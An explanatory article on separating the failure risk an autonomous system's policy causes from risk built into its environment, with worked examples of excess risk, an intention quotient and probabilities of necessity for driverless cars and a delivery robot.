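# Separating risk caused by a policy from risk built into the environment

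## What it means to split risk between a policy and its environment

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a driverless car or a software agent that books flights online. The risk that such a system fails may come partly from how it chooses and partly from hazards that no choice could have removed. For example, a driverless car may hit a pedestrian because it was going too fast for the street, or because the pedestrian stepped out from behind a van two metres ahead, too late for any braking to help.

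A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Its *environment* is everything that affects the outcome but that the system does not choose. This includes chance and, in models with a single decision-maker, other people, so a drunk driver in the next lane is part of a driverless car's environment. Engineers want to separate the two sources of risk because the policy is usually easier to change than the streets. The separation also matters to regulators and courts, who have to decide what the company behind the system should be held responsible for.

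### Why a raw failure rate misleads

Suppose one agent fails on 9% of its jobs in an environment where the best possible agent would fail on 8%. A second agent fails on 4% of its jobs in an environment where the best possible agent would fail on 1%. The first agent's choices add one percentage point of risk and the second's add three, even though the first agent fails more than twice as often.

Gaps of this kind are large on real roads. *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), a summary of two studies by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, reports that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Across the 50 most populous US urban areas, the fatal-crash rate on surface streets is 2.3 times the rate on freeways. A mediocre driver in Boston could easily have a better safety record than a good driver in Memphis.

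The type of road can account for most of an apparent safety advantage. Tesla's quarterly reports gave a lower crash rate for cars using Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates under a human's supervision, than for Teslas using only features such as automatic emergency braking. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, put the reported difference at 43%. But 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, against 30% of the other miles. In a large study of ordinary drivers, crashes per mile were about twice as frequent off the freeway as on it. On those figures, a driver of constant skill who switched from the non-Autopilot mix of roads to the Autopilot mix would have about 37% fewer crashes per mile. After Goodall adjusted for road type, Autopilot's advantage shrank to 10%. The adjustment is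 rough, since the road mix came from a study of only 28 vehicles and Goodall had to assume that the freeway ratio for ordinary drivers also held for Teslas.

Official data have the same weakness. California required companies testing driverless cars to report disengagements, the times when the automated system gave up control or a human tester took over. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that each company chose its own vehicles and routes, so a disengagement rate reflects the test conditions as well as the system. The crash reports that companies file with the US road-safety regulator come without a matching count of miles, and a big fleet will produce more reports just by driving more. Dividing by miles corrects for fleet size but not for how difficult the miles were.

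In software, the environment itself can be broken. Developers train web agents on practice websites that language models generate, and many of these sites have dead links or missing buttons. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 500 such sites and found that only 48.6% of the tasks on them were feasible. Even an agent that made no mistakes would have failed more than half the tasks. After the researchers repaired the sites, the feasible share rose to 94.8%.

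Comparing agents under matched conditions helps, but it does not isolate the environment's share of the risk. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, calculated that human drivers who covered the same places and hours as Waymo's fleet would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver, largely because the fleet works late at night in dense areas. Human crash rates climb after midnight partly because of darkness and partly because of tired or drunk drivers. A drunk driver who swerves into a driverless taxi is a hazard in the taxi's environment. But when a drunk driver hits a tree, the cause is the driver's own bad policy, and the crash is little evidence of the danger a sober machine faces on the same road. A matched human crash rate is therefore a fair benchmark for comparing a machine with people, but it does not measure the risk that nobody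 could avoid.

### States, actions and the best available policy

To define risk that "nobody could avoid", researchers usually start from a *Markov decision process*, a simple mathematical model of acting under uncertainty. It has a set of states, each describing one way the world can be, and a set of actions. At each time step, the agent observes the current state and takes an action, and the world then moves to a new state. The probability of moving to each new state, called a transition probability, depends on the current state and action. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability doesn't also depend on earlier states or actions.

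In this model, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) adds a set of error states, which are undesirable or dangerous and end the run. Its example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The paper defines the risk of a policy π from a starting state s as the probability that an agent following π from s ends up in an error state. This is the *failure probability*, F(π, s).

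Geibel and Wysotzki track failures separately from the plant's output, recording a 1 if a run ends in an error state and a 0 if it does not. The average of these values over many runs is the failure probability, so a standard learning method for finding high-reward policies can, with small changes, also find the policy with the least risk. They object to treating the explosion as a very large penalty that the agent weighs against the plant's output, because the designer would then not know how likely an explosion was.

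The least risk is usually not zero. The *unavoidable risk* from a starting state is the lowest failure probability that any allowed policy could achieve from there, and the *excess risk* of a policy is what remains after subtraction:

excess risk of π from s = F(π, s) − the minimum of F(π′, s) over all allowed policies π′

*Debugging a Policy*, a 2022 paper by Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, introduced a method for testing software policies based on this kind of gap. Earlier methods searched for any sequence of events that made a policy fail. Steinmetz and colleagues argued that a policy is not to blame for an unavoidable failure, so they counted a state as a "bug" only if some other policy would do better from it. The policy's action in that state may still be good, because the mistake may come ten steps later. A positive gap therefore shows that the policy makes a mistake somewhere from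 that state onward, but doesn't show where.

The split between unavoidable and excess risk depends on which policies are allowed. If never driving counts as an allowed policy, almost every crash on record was avoidable. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) calculated the highest and lowest collision probabilities open to a simulated car. They excluded policies that drive unreasonably slowly, such as stopping when no other road user is near. That restriction seems sensible, but it comes from a judgement about what cars are for, not from the mathematics. Allowing slower driving would lower the unavoidable risk and raise the excess risk of the same car on the same street.

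### A delivery robot with two routes

A small invented case shows how much can turn on such choices. A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across town by route A or route B. Half of all days are calm and half are stormy, and the robot has no way of telling which kind of day it is. The chance of a failed delivery depends on the route and the weather:

| | Calm day | Stormy day |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1% | 9% |
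| Route B | 5% | 3% |

The robot always takes route A. Over many days, it fails 1% of the time on half of them and 9% of the time on the other half, for an overall failure rate of 5%.

Two people can accept every number in the table and still disagree about how much of that 5% the robot caused. A critic could point out that on stormy days route A is three times as dangerous as route B. A defender could reply that on calm days route A is five times as safe, and that a robot without a weather sensor cannot choose its route by the weather. They disagree about which policy to compare the robot with, and in particular whether that policy may use a weather report that the robot never had.

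Sorting failures into bad luck and bad choice does not fully separate environment risk from policy risk. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers on safe machine learning and proposed definitions of roughly this kind. There is "domain risk" where the same action in the same state could have turned out better, and "policy risk" where a different action might have. A robot's failed delivery on route A fits both definitions, because route A usually works and route B might have worked too. A failure on route B would also fit both. The definitions are useful for listing the ways things can go wrong, but measuring each share of the risk requires probabilities and a stated alternative.

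### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether a failure was "the system's fault" may have any of three questions in mind.

One question is how much the policy adds to risk on average. It concerns how the policy generally chooses across all the situations the agent is likely to meet, so excess risk is the natural answer. The question applies even if no failure has happened yet. For example, a regulator deciding whether to license a thousand delivery robots would ask about their average risk beforehand.

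Another question is whether a particular failure was avoidable. Suppose the robot takes route A on a stormy afternoon and gets stuck in a flooded underpass. Whether route B would have saved that parcel is a question about a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened had something been different, and the counterfactual has to include the same storm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) makes the same point about an agent in a room with a vase, where a person has a 10% chance of walking in. The agent should stay out of the person's way if someone comes, and should not break the vase if nobody does. To judge the agent's effect on a given occasion, the paper compares it with what would have happened on that occasion, with the person either coming or not, and rejects a comparison with a mixture of 90% empty room and 10% visitor.

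Courts have used a similar distinction for decades in cases about toxic substances. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a reference manual for US judges, separates general causation (can this substance cause the disease?) from specific causation (did it cause this person's disease?). Studies from the 1950s found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. But non-smokers die of it too, and Green and colleagues hold that epidemiology cannot infer the cause of one plaintiff's illness from a group's risk. Courts make that inference anyway, by reasoning from probabilities. *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025), a chapter of the manual's fourth edition, keeps the distinction and includes among its questions for an expert witness how likely the disease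 would have been without the exposure. The parallel with autonomous systems is loose in one respect, because general causation is a yes-or-no question while excess risk is an amount.

The remaining question is who should answer for the failure. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) distinguishes four senses of "responsible": being a cause of an outcome, having the tasks or duties of a role, being liable to a legal sanction, and being open to moral blame. It argues that an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but cannot have moral or legal duties, because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. If the robot loses a parcel, any duty to pay for it falls on a person or a company. Cano Córdoba and colleagues add that accountability requires distinguishing between intended harm, negligent design and true accident, and a failure probability alone does not show which occurred.

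Accounts differ on whether responsibility requires causation. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causing the outcome as a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024), on responsibility for safety-critical AI, accepts that causation is generally thought necessary for moral responsibility, but notes that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. If vicarious responsibility is possible, even a perfect division of the risk between policy and environment would leave part of the legal question open, because the robot's owner might have chosen the best policy available and still owe the customer for the parcel.

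Several kinds of evidence are relevant to these questions, but few address more than one or two of them. Mathematical theory defines the quantities exactly, including ways to share responsibility among several agents, but it needs a model in which the probabilities are known. Crash records from driverless fleets and experiments that repair defective software tasks are mostly informative about average risk. To examine whether a given failure was avoidable, researchers can use simulations to replay a single dangerous situation with a different policy in control, sometimes a model of a competent human driver. Accident investigations address the same question using physical evidence and vehicle logs, and they often also examine the conduct of the people and companies involved. Surveys record whom the public blames, which may differ from whom the law holds liable. Safety standards and liability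 rules specify who is responsible for what, and many assume something about what a careful driver or a reasonable design would have achieved.

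## Theory: comparing a policy with the best one available

Excess risk is a policy's failure probability minus the unavoidable risk, which is the failure probability of the best allowed policy. Engineers can estimate the first by running the system many times and counting the failures. They have to calculate the second from a model of the environment, because perhaps nobody has ever built the best allowed policy.

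### Working backwards from failure

Write m(s) for the unavoidable risk from state s. (Programs that do the calculation usually label it P(min).) In a failure state m equals 1, and in a state where the run has ended safely it equals 0. Anywhere else, each action leads to several possible next states with known probabilities. Averaging m over those next states gives m(s, a), the lowest failure probability still achievable after action a. The best action is the one with the smallest average:

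m(s, a) = the sum, over next states s′, of the probability of s′ × m(s′)

m(s) = the minimum of m(s, a) over all available actions a

*Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives the same equations, with a maximum in place of the minimum, for the highest probability of reaching a target. To solve them, a computer gives failure states the value 1 and every other state the value 0, recalculates each state's value from those of the states that can follow it, and repeats until the values settle. The effect of a failure state spreads back one step in each round.

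*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the children's board game Orchard to introduce Storm, a program for this kind of calculation. The players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. In the smallest version there are two apples and two cherries, the raven starts two steps away, and a die has four equally likely results. "Apple" or "cherry" lets the player pick that fruit if any is left, "raven" moves the raven one step, and "basket", the only result that involves a choice, lets the player pick either fruit.

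Suppose one apple is left and the raven is one step away. Rolling an apple or a basket wins the game, a raven loses it, and a cherry changes nothing, so the chance of losing is 1/3. With two apples left, the players have to survive that situation twice, and the chance of losing is 5/9. With one apple and one cherry left, it is 1/2. Now suppose two apples and one cherry are left and the die shows a basket. Taking an apple leads to the position with a 1/2 chance of losing and taking the cherry leads to the one with 5/9, so the player should take an apple.

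Repeating this calculation back to the start of the game gives an unavoidable risk of 42.9%. A player who makes the wrong choice at every opportunity loses 44.4% of the time, so nearly all the risk in this version of Orchard comes from the dice.

A computer can easily solve Volk and colleagues' model of the full game, which has about 22,500 states, but the computed values may be inaccurate. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model-checking programs had no sound rule for when to stop until about a decade ago. They approached the true value from below and could stop while still far from it. If an old calculation underestimated the unavoidable risk, a policy whose total risk was measured accurately would appear to have more excess risk than it did. Newer methods also approach the value from above and stop when the two estimates are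 close together.

### Locating the excess

The total excess risk does not show which decisions produced it, but an exact identity breaks it into steps. Define the cost of an action as the amount by which it raises the lowest achievable failure probability, m(s, a) − m(s). In the Orchard position above, taking the cherry costs 5/9 − 1/2, or 5.6 percentage points. The best action always costs zero, and no action can cost less than that. For a policy π that starts in state s₀, the identity is:

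F(π, s₀) − m(s₀) = the expected sum, over all steps of a run under π, of m(s, a) − m(s)

This holds because m starts each run at m(s₀) and ends at 1 if the run fails or 0 if it doesn't. Its average final value over many runs is therefore the policy's failure probability, and its average total change is that probability minus m(s₀), which is the excess risk.

Each step changes m in two stages. First the agent picks an action, and m rises by m(s, a) − m(s). Then the environment moves to a random next state, and m may go up or down. These random changes average out to zero, because m(s, a) is by definition the average of m over the next states. So, on average, the total change in m equals the sum of the increases from the agent's actions.

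As a check, we can add up the effects of the bad Orchard player's mistakes. A wrong choice is possible only when one tree has two pieces of fruit, the other has one, and the die shows a basket. This happens with the raven two steps away in 18.75% of games, where the mistake worsens the player's chances by 5.1 percentage points, and with the raven one step away in 9.4% of games, where it worsens them by 5.6. Multiplying each frequency by its effect and adding the results gives 1.5 points, the difference between 44.4% and 42.9%.

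The general result is called the performance difference lemma. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (Blanchet, Hao and Xu, 2026) proves the version that compares a policy with the optimal one, and credits the classical form to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002). *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also cites Howard's 1960 work. Blanchet and colleagues state the lemma for rewards, but it also applies to risk if each failure gets a reward of minus one.

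The expectation is over the states that the policy visits, so a terrible action in a state the agent never enters adds nothing. The loss from each action is calculated as if every later choice were perfect. The loss from a mistake at step three doesn't include the effect of a second mistake at step ten, which is counted separately.

Engineers can use a similar sum to keep a learning system safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) describes a supervisor that overrides an action if it would raise the chance of an unsafe event too far above its level under a backup policy. If each permitted action adds very little risk, the whole run also adds little relative to the backup, provided there are not too many decisions. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so a permitted increase of one in a million per decision could add as much as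 3.6 percentage points. As Blanchet and colleagues point out, shorter actions also have smaller effects, so a sensible threshold would shrink as decisions become more frequent.

### What the best policy is allowed to know

The delivery robot from the previous section always takes route A and fails on 5% of days. If policies can't observe the weather, the best one always takes route B and fails on 4% of days, since choosing at random would fail at a rate between 4% and 5%. The robot's excess risk is then 1 percentage point. If policies can observe the weather, the best one takes A on calm days and B on stormy days and fails on 2% of days, so the robot's excess risk is 3 points. Taking A adds no excess risk on calm days and 6 points on stormy days, which make up half of all days.

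The robot behaves identically in both comparisons, but when the baseline policy has a weather report, 2 of the 5 points are attributed to the robot instead of the environment. It may be clearer to report three parts: 2 points that even a well-informed robot would face, 2 that come from not knowing the weather, and 1 that comes from choosing badly given what the robot knew.

People will disagree about who is responsible for the middle part. The robot could not have removed it by choosing a different route, so it is not a defect in how the robot uses its information. The designer could have removed it if a cheap sensor or a public forecast was available. If nobody could have predicted the storm, it was part of the environment.

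Researchers face the same gap when they train a "student" policy with help from a "teacher" that sees the full state. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) uses "optimal" only for the best policy possible with the student's limited view, because the teacher's optimum is "generally unattainable for the student".

Limited sight also makes the baseline harder to calculate. The standard model for an agent that sees only part of the state is the partially observable Markov decision process. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, review what computers can do with it. When the agent sees everything, an algorithm can find the best achievable probability in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. When the agent's view is partial and there is no time limit, the answer depends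 on what counts as failure:

- If failure means entering a bad state, such as a crash, an algorithm can approximate the lowest failure probability as closely as anyone likes.
- If failure means never reaching a goal, no algorithm can do this for every model, even with a permitted error of one third.

Exact questions still cannot be answered in either case. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) notes that many basic quantitative problems, including some about avoiding bad states, are undecidable when the state is only partially observable. This does not rule out approximating the lowest failure probability.

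These impossibility results rule out a single method that works for every model, but many practical cases are easier. Fijalkow and colleagues give an approximation algorithm for a class of models that includes those like the robot's, where the weather is hidden but stays the same for the whole trip. A deadline also makes the calculation possible, though it can still be enormous.

### Which policies count as doing the job

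If failure means losing a parcel on the way and the robot is allowed to stay at home, the unavoidable risk is zero, because a robot that stays at home never gets a parcel stuck in a flooded underpass. The comparison then attributes all 5 points of risk to the robot's policy. Less extreme policies raise the same problem. A robot that can see the weather might wait for a calm day and then take route A. This would cut the risk to 1%, but parcels would arrive one day late on average if each day's weather is independent of the last.

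| Policies allowed in the comparison | Unavoidable risk | Excess risk of always taking A |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver today, without a weather report | 4% | 1 point |
| Deliver today, with a weather report | 2% | 3 points |
| Wait for a calm day if necessary | 1% | 4 points |
| Stay at home | 0% | 5 points |

One remedy is to count an undelivered parcel as a failure, so that a policy of staying at home always fails. This works tolerably for parcels, but for a car it would count a safe roadside stop as a failure, along with a collision. Researchers therefore tend to keep the narrow definition of failure and restrict the set of policies instead.

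Someone has to choose which policies to include in the comparison, and the parties to a dispute will predictably want different sets, because a wider set can lower the unavoidable risk but never raise it. A delivery company would like to compare its robot only with robots that keep to the timetable, while a customer who lost a parcel would like to include robots that wait. They could settle this in the delivery contract. A pedestrian has no contract with a carmaker, so there is a stronger case for a public authority to decide how much delay drivers must accept for safety.

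It would also help to decide on the set of allowed policies before anything goes wrong, since after a crash it is easy to think of a policy that would have prevented it. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) similarly recommends that all stakeholders agree in advance on how much evidence a finding of intention requires.

### Adding the worst policy

Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare a policy with the worst one available as well as the best, because they want to know whether an agent that caused harm was acting as if it meant to. They define two quantities for each state:

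scope of agency = highest failure probability − lowest failure probability

intention quotient = (the policy's failure probability − the lowest) ÷ scope of agency

The scope of agency is the amount by which the agent's choices could change the risk. The intention quotient is 0 for the best allowed policy and 1 for the worst. Multiplying the two gives the excess risk. (With several agents, Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same excess as the total responsibility to be shared out.)

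Cano Córdoba and colleagues call a sequence of states leading to an accident a trace. They average the scope over all the states in the trace. They also average the quotient, but give more weight to states with a larger scope, so that the states where the agent could make the most difference count the most.

Their test case is a simulated street with a crosswalk. A parked truck blocks the car's view, part of the road is slippery, and the car hits a pedestrian who is crossing. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, and its top speed is 5 metres per second. The pedestrian moves at random but tends to use the crosswalk and avoid the car. The model has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions.

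The comparison excludes any policy that stops the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. This rules out a car that never sets off, but as written it still allows one that moves at 1 metre per second. The 2023 paper and the thesis also define a collision loosely, as the car and the pedestrian being within five metres of each other along the street *or* within five metres across it. Taken literally, this would count a car far down the road as a collision. The intended word was presumably "and", but even then a near miss at four metres would count.

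The researchers required an average scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. At or above that level, a quotient of 0.75 or more counted as evidence of intention, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The original trace had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18. On that slippery road with a blocked view, the best and worst drivers would have had fairly similar chances of hitting the pedestrian, so the trace gave too little evidence to judge the car.

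They then generated variations on the accident. Each kept the main sequence of events, including the collision, but changed the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution or the view past the truck. After five variations, the average quotient was 0.78 and the average scope was 0.33. After 20 variations (21 traces in all), they were 0.84 and 0.50, and the researchers found evidence of intentional behaviour.

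The scope only just reached the required level. Cano Córdoba reports that scope is generally high when the road is less slippery and the truck is gone, so the added evidence comes largely from situations in which the car had more control than it had in the accident. Using these situations is reasonable if the aim is to learn how the car generally drives, but it does not make the original collision any more avoidable. The result also depends on which variations the analyst chooses, since including more dry roads would raise the average scope.

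The team also ran three different driving policies through the same scenario. The thesis reveals how Cano Córdoba had designed them:

| How the car was programmed | Traces used | Quotient | Scope | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it could | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| To ignore the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
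| To drive cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The method sorted the three correctly, but they were handmade examples chosen to be different, and Cano Córdoba presents the result as a demonstration. According to the thesis, a fuller validation would test whether the scores match people's judgements of what each car intended.

### Is a near-worst policy malicious or just badly designed?

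A high quotient is most convincing as a sign of intention when the scope is large, because doing almost as much harm as possible usually takes some effort. To hit a pedestrian who is trying to stay out of the way, a car has to track the pedestrian and wait for a vulnerable moment. The car that ignored the pedestrian scored only 0.53, and Cano Córdoba suggests that negligence and recklessness will generally produce middling scores.

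The delivery robot is a counterexample to any simple version of this rule. If it cannot see the weather, it can only choose between two routes, and always taking A is the worse choice. That policy's quotient is exactly 1, the same as a saboteur's. The high quotient is not itself a sign of malice, though Cano Córdoba and colleagues' threshold would rightly prevent a verdict here because the scope is 0.01.

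Indifference does not reliably produce a score in the middle either. If the comparison policies can observe the weather, the worst of them takes B on calm days and A on stormy ones, and fails 7% of the time. Always taking A then scores 0.6, and always taking B scores 0.4. Both policies ignore the weather, and their scores could have been almost anything if the failure rates in the table were different.

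A large scope doesn't show that a policy takes risks on purpose either. Cano Córdoba describes a car whose camera confuses 30 and 80 on speed signs. In a 30 km/h zone it accelerates to 80, and it would get the same score as a car that speeds on purpose, even though it speeds only because it misread the sign. Cano Córdoba accepts this result and calls the flaw "functionally equivalent to intentional overspeeding", since other road users face the same systematic danger either way.

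That is a good argument for treating the flaw as serious, but a weaker one about intention. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites a definition by the legal theorist Duff: someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The car with the faulty camera meets none of these conditions for speeding. The intention quotient is calculated from what the agent does, not what it believes, so it can't distinguish this car from one that speeds intentionally.

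The thesis lists three reasons why an agent that intends an outcome might still score below 1: its training ended early, it was balancing several goals, or it learned in a slightly different environment. All three can also push a harmless agent's score up. For example, a car trained mainly to arrive on time could get a high score for collisions without tending to seek them out.

The thesis adds two things that help a little. The first is a test for commitment, which requires the quotient to stay high from some point onwards for as long as the outcome is possible but not nearly certain. The misread speed sign would pass this test, but a single bad decision often would not. The second is a proof that measuring avoidance instead of harm leaves the scope unchanged and turns a quotient of q into 1 − q, so the cautious car's 0.14 for hitting the pedestrian is equivalent to 0.86 for avoiding the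 pedestrian.

A high quotient with a large scope is good evidence of a dangerous policy and weaker evidence of a malicious one. To tell the two apart, an investigator could move the pedestrian and see whether the car changes its behaviour in ways that keep a collision likely. The investigator could also check what the car's sensors detected and use the training records to find out what the car was rewarded for. The *Model-Free RL Agents* paper suggests that an agent directly rewarded for an outcome could plausibly be said to desire it.

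### The need for a correct model

This section assumes that the model's probabilities are right, and a small error in one of them can change the result. Suppose route B fails on 5% of stormy days, not the 3% in the table. Its average failure rate is then 5%, the same as route A's, and the robot that cannot see the weather has no excess risk.

Such errors tend to make the computed unavoidable risk too low, because the calculation picks whichever policy looks safest in the model and so favours policies whose dangers the model understates. The agent then tends to look worse than it is. One partial remedy, which Storm allows, is to enter a range for each uncertain probability. If we know only that route B fails on between 2% and 6% of stormy days, the robot's excess risk is between 0 and 1.5 points.

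Cano Córdoba and colleagues say their method requires a correct model and acknowledge that in many cases none exists. They hope that increasingly realistic simulators will help. The method also requires the agent's policy in a form that the model checker can read, so if a neural network controls a car, its policy would first have to be translated faithfully, at least for the states that matter. Where exact calculation takes too much computation, they suggest estimating the probabilities from simulated runs, which takes less computation but is less precise.

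Other people are especially hard to model. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat the pedestrian's behavior as random and argue that this is harmless for judging a single agent, provided the probabilities are accurate. But pedestrians adapt to the cars around them. If every car braked as early as the best policy does, people might step into the road more boldly, and probabilities based on their behavior around today's drivers would no longer give the right unavoidable risk.

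## Theory: asking whether one particular failure was avoidable

Suppose the delivery robot, which always takes route A, loses a parcel on a stormy day. Its excess risk over a policy of always taking route B is one percentage point, but that is an average over all days. The customer wants to know whether this parcel would have arrived by route B.

### Splitting one outcome into skill and luck

One approach is to divide up the outcome of the single trip. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, begin with two people who each buy a ticket in a fair lottery, which one of them wins. Both had the same expected winnings when they picked their numbers, so the winner's choice contributed nothing and the draw made all the difference. To extend this to longer sequences of decisions, they treat chance as an imaginary second agent called "nature", which moves after each of the real agent's actions.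 An action counts as skill to the extent that it changes the expected outcome, and a move by nature counts as luck to the extent that it changes the expected outcome again:

outcome = expected outcome at the start + changes due to the agent's actions + changes due to nature's moves

Each expectation is calculated as if some reference policy will make the remaining decisions. The sum, including the luck terms, is exact for a single run. When it is averaged over many runs, the luck terms cancel and the formula becomes the performance difference lemma from the previous section.

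We can apply this to the robot by scoring a lost parcel as 100 points and a delivered one as 0, so that the expected score is the probability of failure in percent. Nature moves twice, first setting the weather and then determining whether the parcel arrives.

| | Reference policy: always A | Reference policy: always B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at the start | 5 | 4 |
| The robot takes route A | 0 | 1 |
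| The day turns out stormy | 4 | 4 |
| The parcel is lost | 91 | 91 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The robot's choice of route A raises the expected score from 4 to 5 compared with a policy of always taking B, but makes no difference compared with the robot's own policy, which would also have taken A.

The customer cannot tell from that single point whether the failure was avoidable. The robot gets the same point on a calm day when the parcel arrives safely, and the sum is then 4 + 1 − 4 − 1 = 0. In effect, the method assigns the excess risk of route A to every trip, whatever happens on it.

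The result also depends on how the analyst orders the events. If the weather comes before the choice, as though the robot could have seen the storm, the split against always-B becomes 4 − 1 + 6 + 91. The robot's choice now counts for 6 points, even though the robot did the same thing.

Pan and Schölkopf designed the split to help agents learn from experience. In tests on five simplified Atari games, agents that estimated both skill and luck outperformed agents that ignored luck in the games with random events. This is good evidence for using the split in training, but little evidence for using it to assign blame.

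Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, divide up the variation in outcomes across many games rather than the outcome of a single game. They studied poker hands between human players and the program DeepStack, and found that the cards typically explained between 0% and 2% of the variation in a player's profit per hand. They warn that this figure does not measure luck, partly because players also act at random. A similar calculation for the robot would not help the customer, because an agent that always does the same thing adds nothing to the variation in its results, however bad that thing is.

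### The probability of necessity

A more direct measure is the *probability of necessity*. For the robot, this is the probability that route B would have delivered the parcel, given that the robot took route A and lost it. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how tightly failure rates constrain its value.

Imagine 1,000 days. Route A would fail on 50 of them and route B on 40, but the rates do not show how many days are on both lists. If all 40 of B's bad days are also bad days for A, then B would have saved only 10 of the 50 lost parcels, or 20%. If the two lists have no days in common, B would have saved all 50. In general, if A is the riskier route:

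lowest possible value = (A's failure rate − B's failure rate) ÷ A's failure rate

highest possible value = the smaller of A's failure rate and B's success rate, ÷ A's failure rate

For the robot, the limits are 20% and 100%. Tian and Pearl prove that narrowing them requires more data or more assumptions. The formulas also require that no hidden condition influences both the choice of route and the result. This holds for a robot that takes route A every day, whatever the conditions.

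The lower limit is the excess risk as a share of the total risk, so the average does give some information about the single case. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a defendant responsible if an exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. If the risk more than doubles, the probability of necessity must be above 50%, which means the harm would probably not have happened without the exposure. But a smaller increase in risk does not show that the probability is below 50%. For example, route A is only 1.25 times as risky as route B, but every parcel lost on A might still have arrived safely by B.

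Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how much observational data can add to an experiment. When patients are assigned at random, 16 in 1,000 die with a certain drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it. From those figures alone, the lower limit on the probability of necessity is 12.5%. When patients choose for themselves, half take the drug, and 2 in 1,000 users die, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. Non-users who die therefore make up 14 in 1,000 of all patients, the same share that would die if nobody took the drug. This means that none of the users would have died without it, so the probability of necessity is 100%. In the example, terminally ill patients avoid the drug, so a patient's choice is evidence about their health. If a robot takes the same route every day, its route provides no such evidence about the conditions on a particular day.

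More detail about the case can also narrow the limits. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, uses other measured variables, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of which variables affect which. For the robot, knowing the weather helps. On stormy days A fails 9% of the time and B 3%, so B would have saved at least two-thirds of the parcels that A lost. On calm days A fails 1% of the time and B 5%, so B could have saved anywhere from 0% to 100% of the parcels that A lost. Since 90% of A's failures happen on stormy days, B would have saved at least 60% of all the parcels lost on route A.

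This partly answers the customer's question. Given that the parcel was lost in a storm, the probability that it would have arrived by route B is between 67% and 100%, even though the robot's overall excess risk is only one percentage point.

### Identical rates, different answers

To see why a range remains, imagine that chance works by drawing a number from 1 to 100 on each stormy day, and that route A fails on numbers 1 to 9. Route B fails on three numbers out of 100, but there are several ways to arrange this:

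- *Shared chance:* B fails on numbers 1 to 3 of the same draw. Any draw that defeats B also defeats A.
- *Independent chance:* B has a draw of its own and fails on numbers 1 to 3 of that.
- *Opposed chance:* B fails on numbers 10 to 12 of the same draw. The two routes never fail together.

Calm days work in the same way, except that A fails on one number and B on five. The share of A's failures that B would have avoided is then:

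| | Calm-day failures | Stormy-day failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chance | 0% | 67% | 60% |
| Independent chance | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Opposed chance | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every row of this table has the same failure rates, so we can't tell from failure rates which row is right. The robot takes only one route on a given day, and nobody observes what would have happened on the other. A million more deliveries, or an experiment that picked routes at random, would give more precise estimates of the 9% and the 3%, but all three rows predict those same figures.

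Knowing how the routes fail can make one arrangement more plausible. If floods cause the losses, and the underpass on route A floods before the road on route B, shared chance is a good description. If punctures and thieves cause them, independence seems better. Chance might be opposed if a west wind brings down trees on one road and an east wind brings them down on the other.

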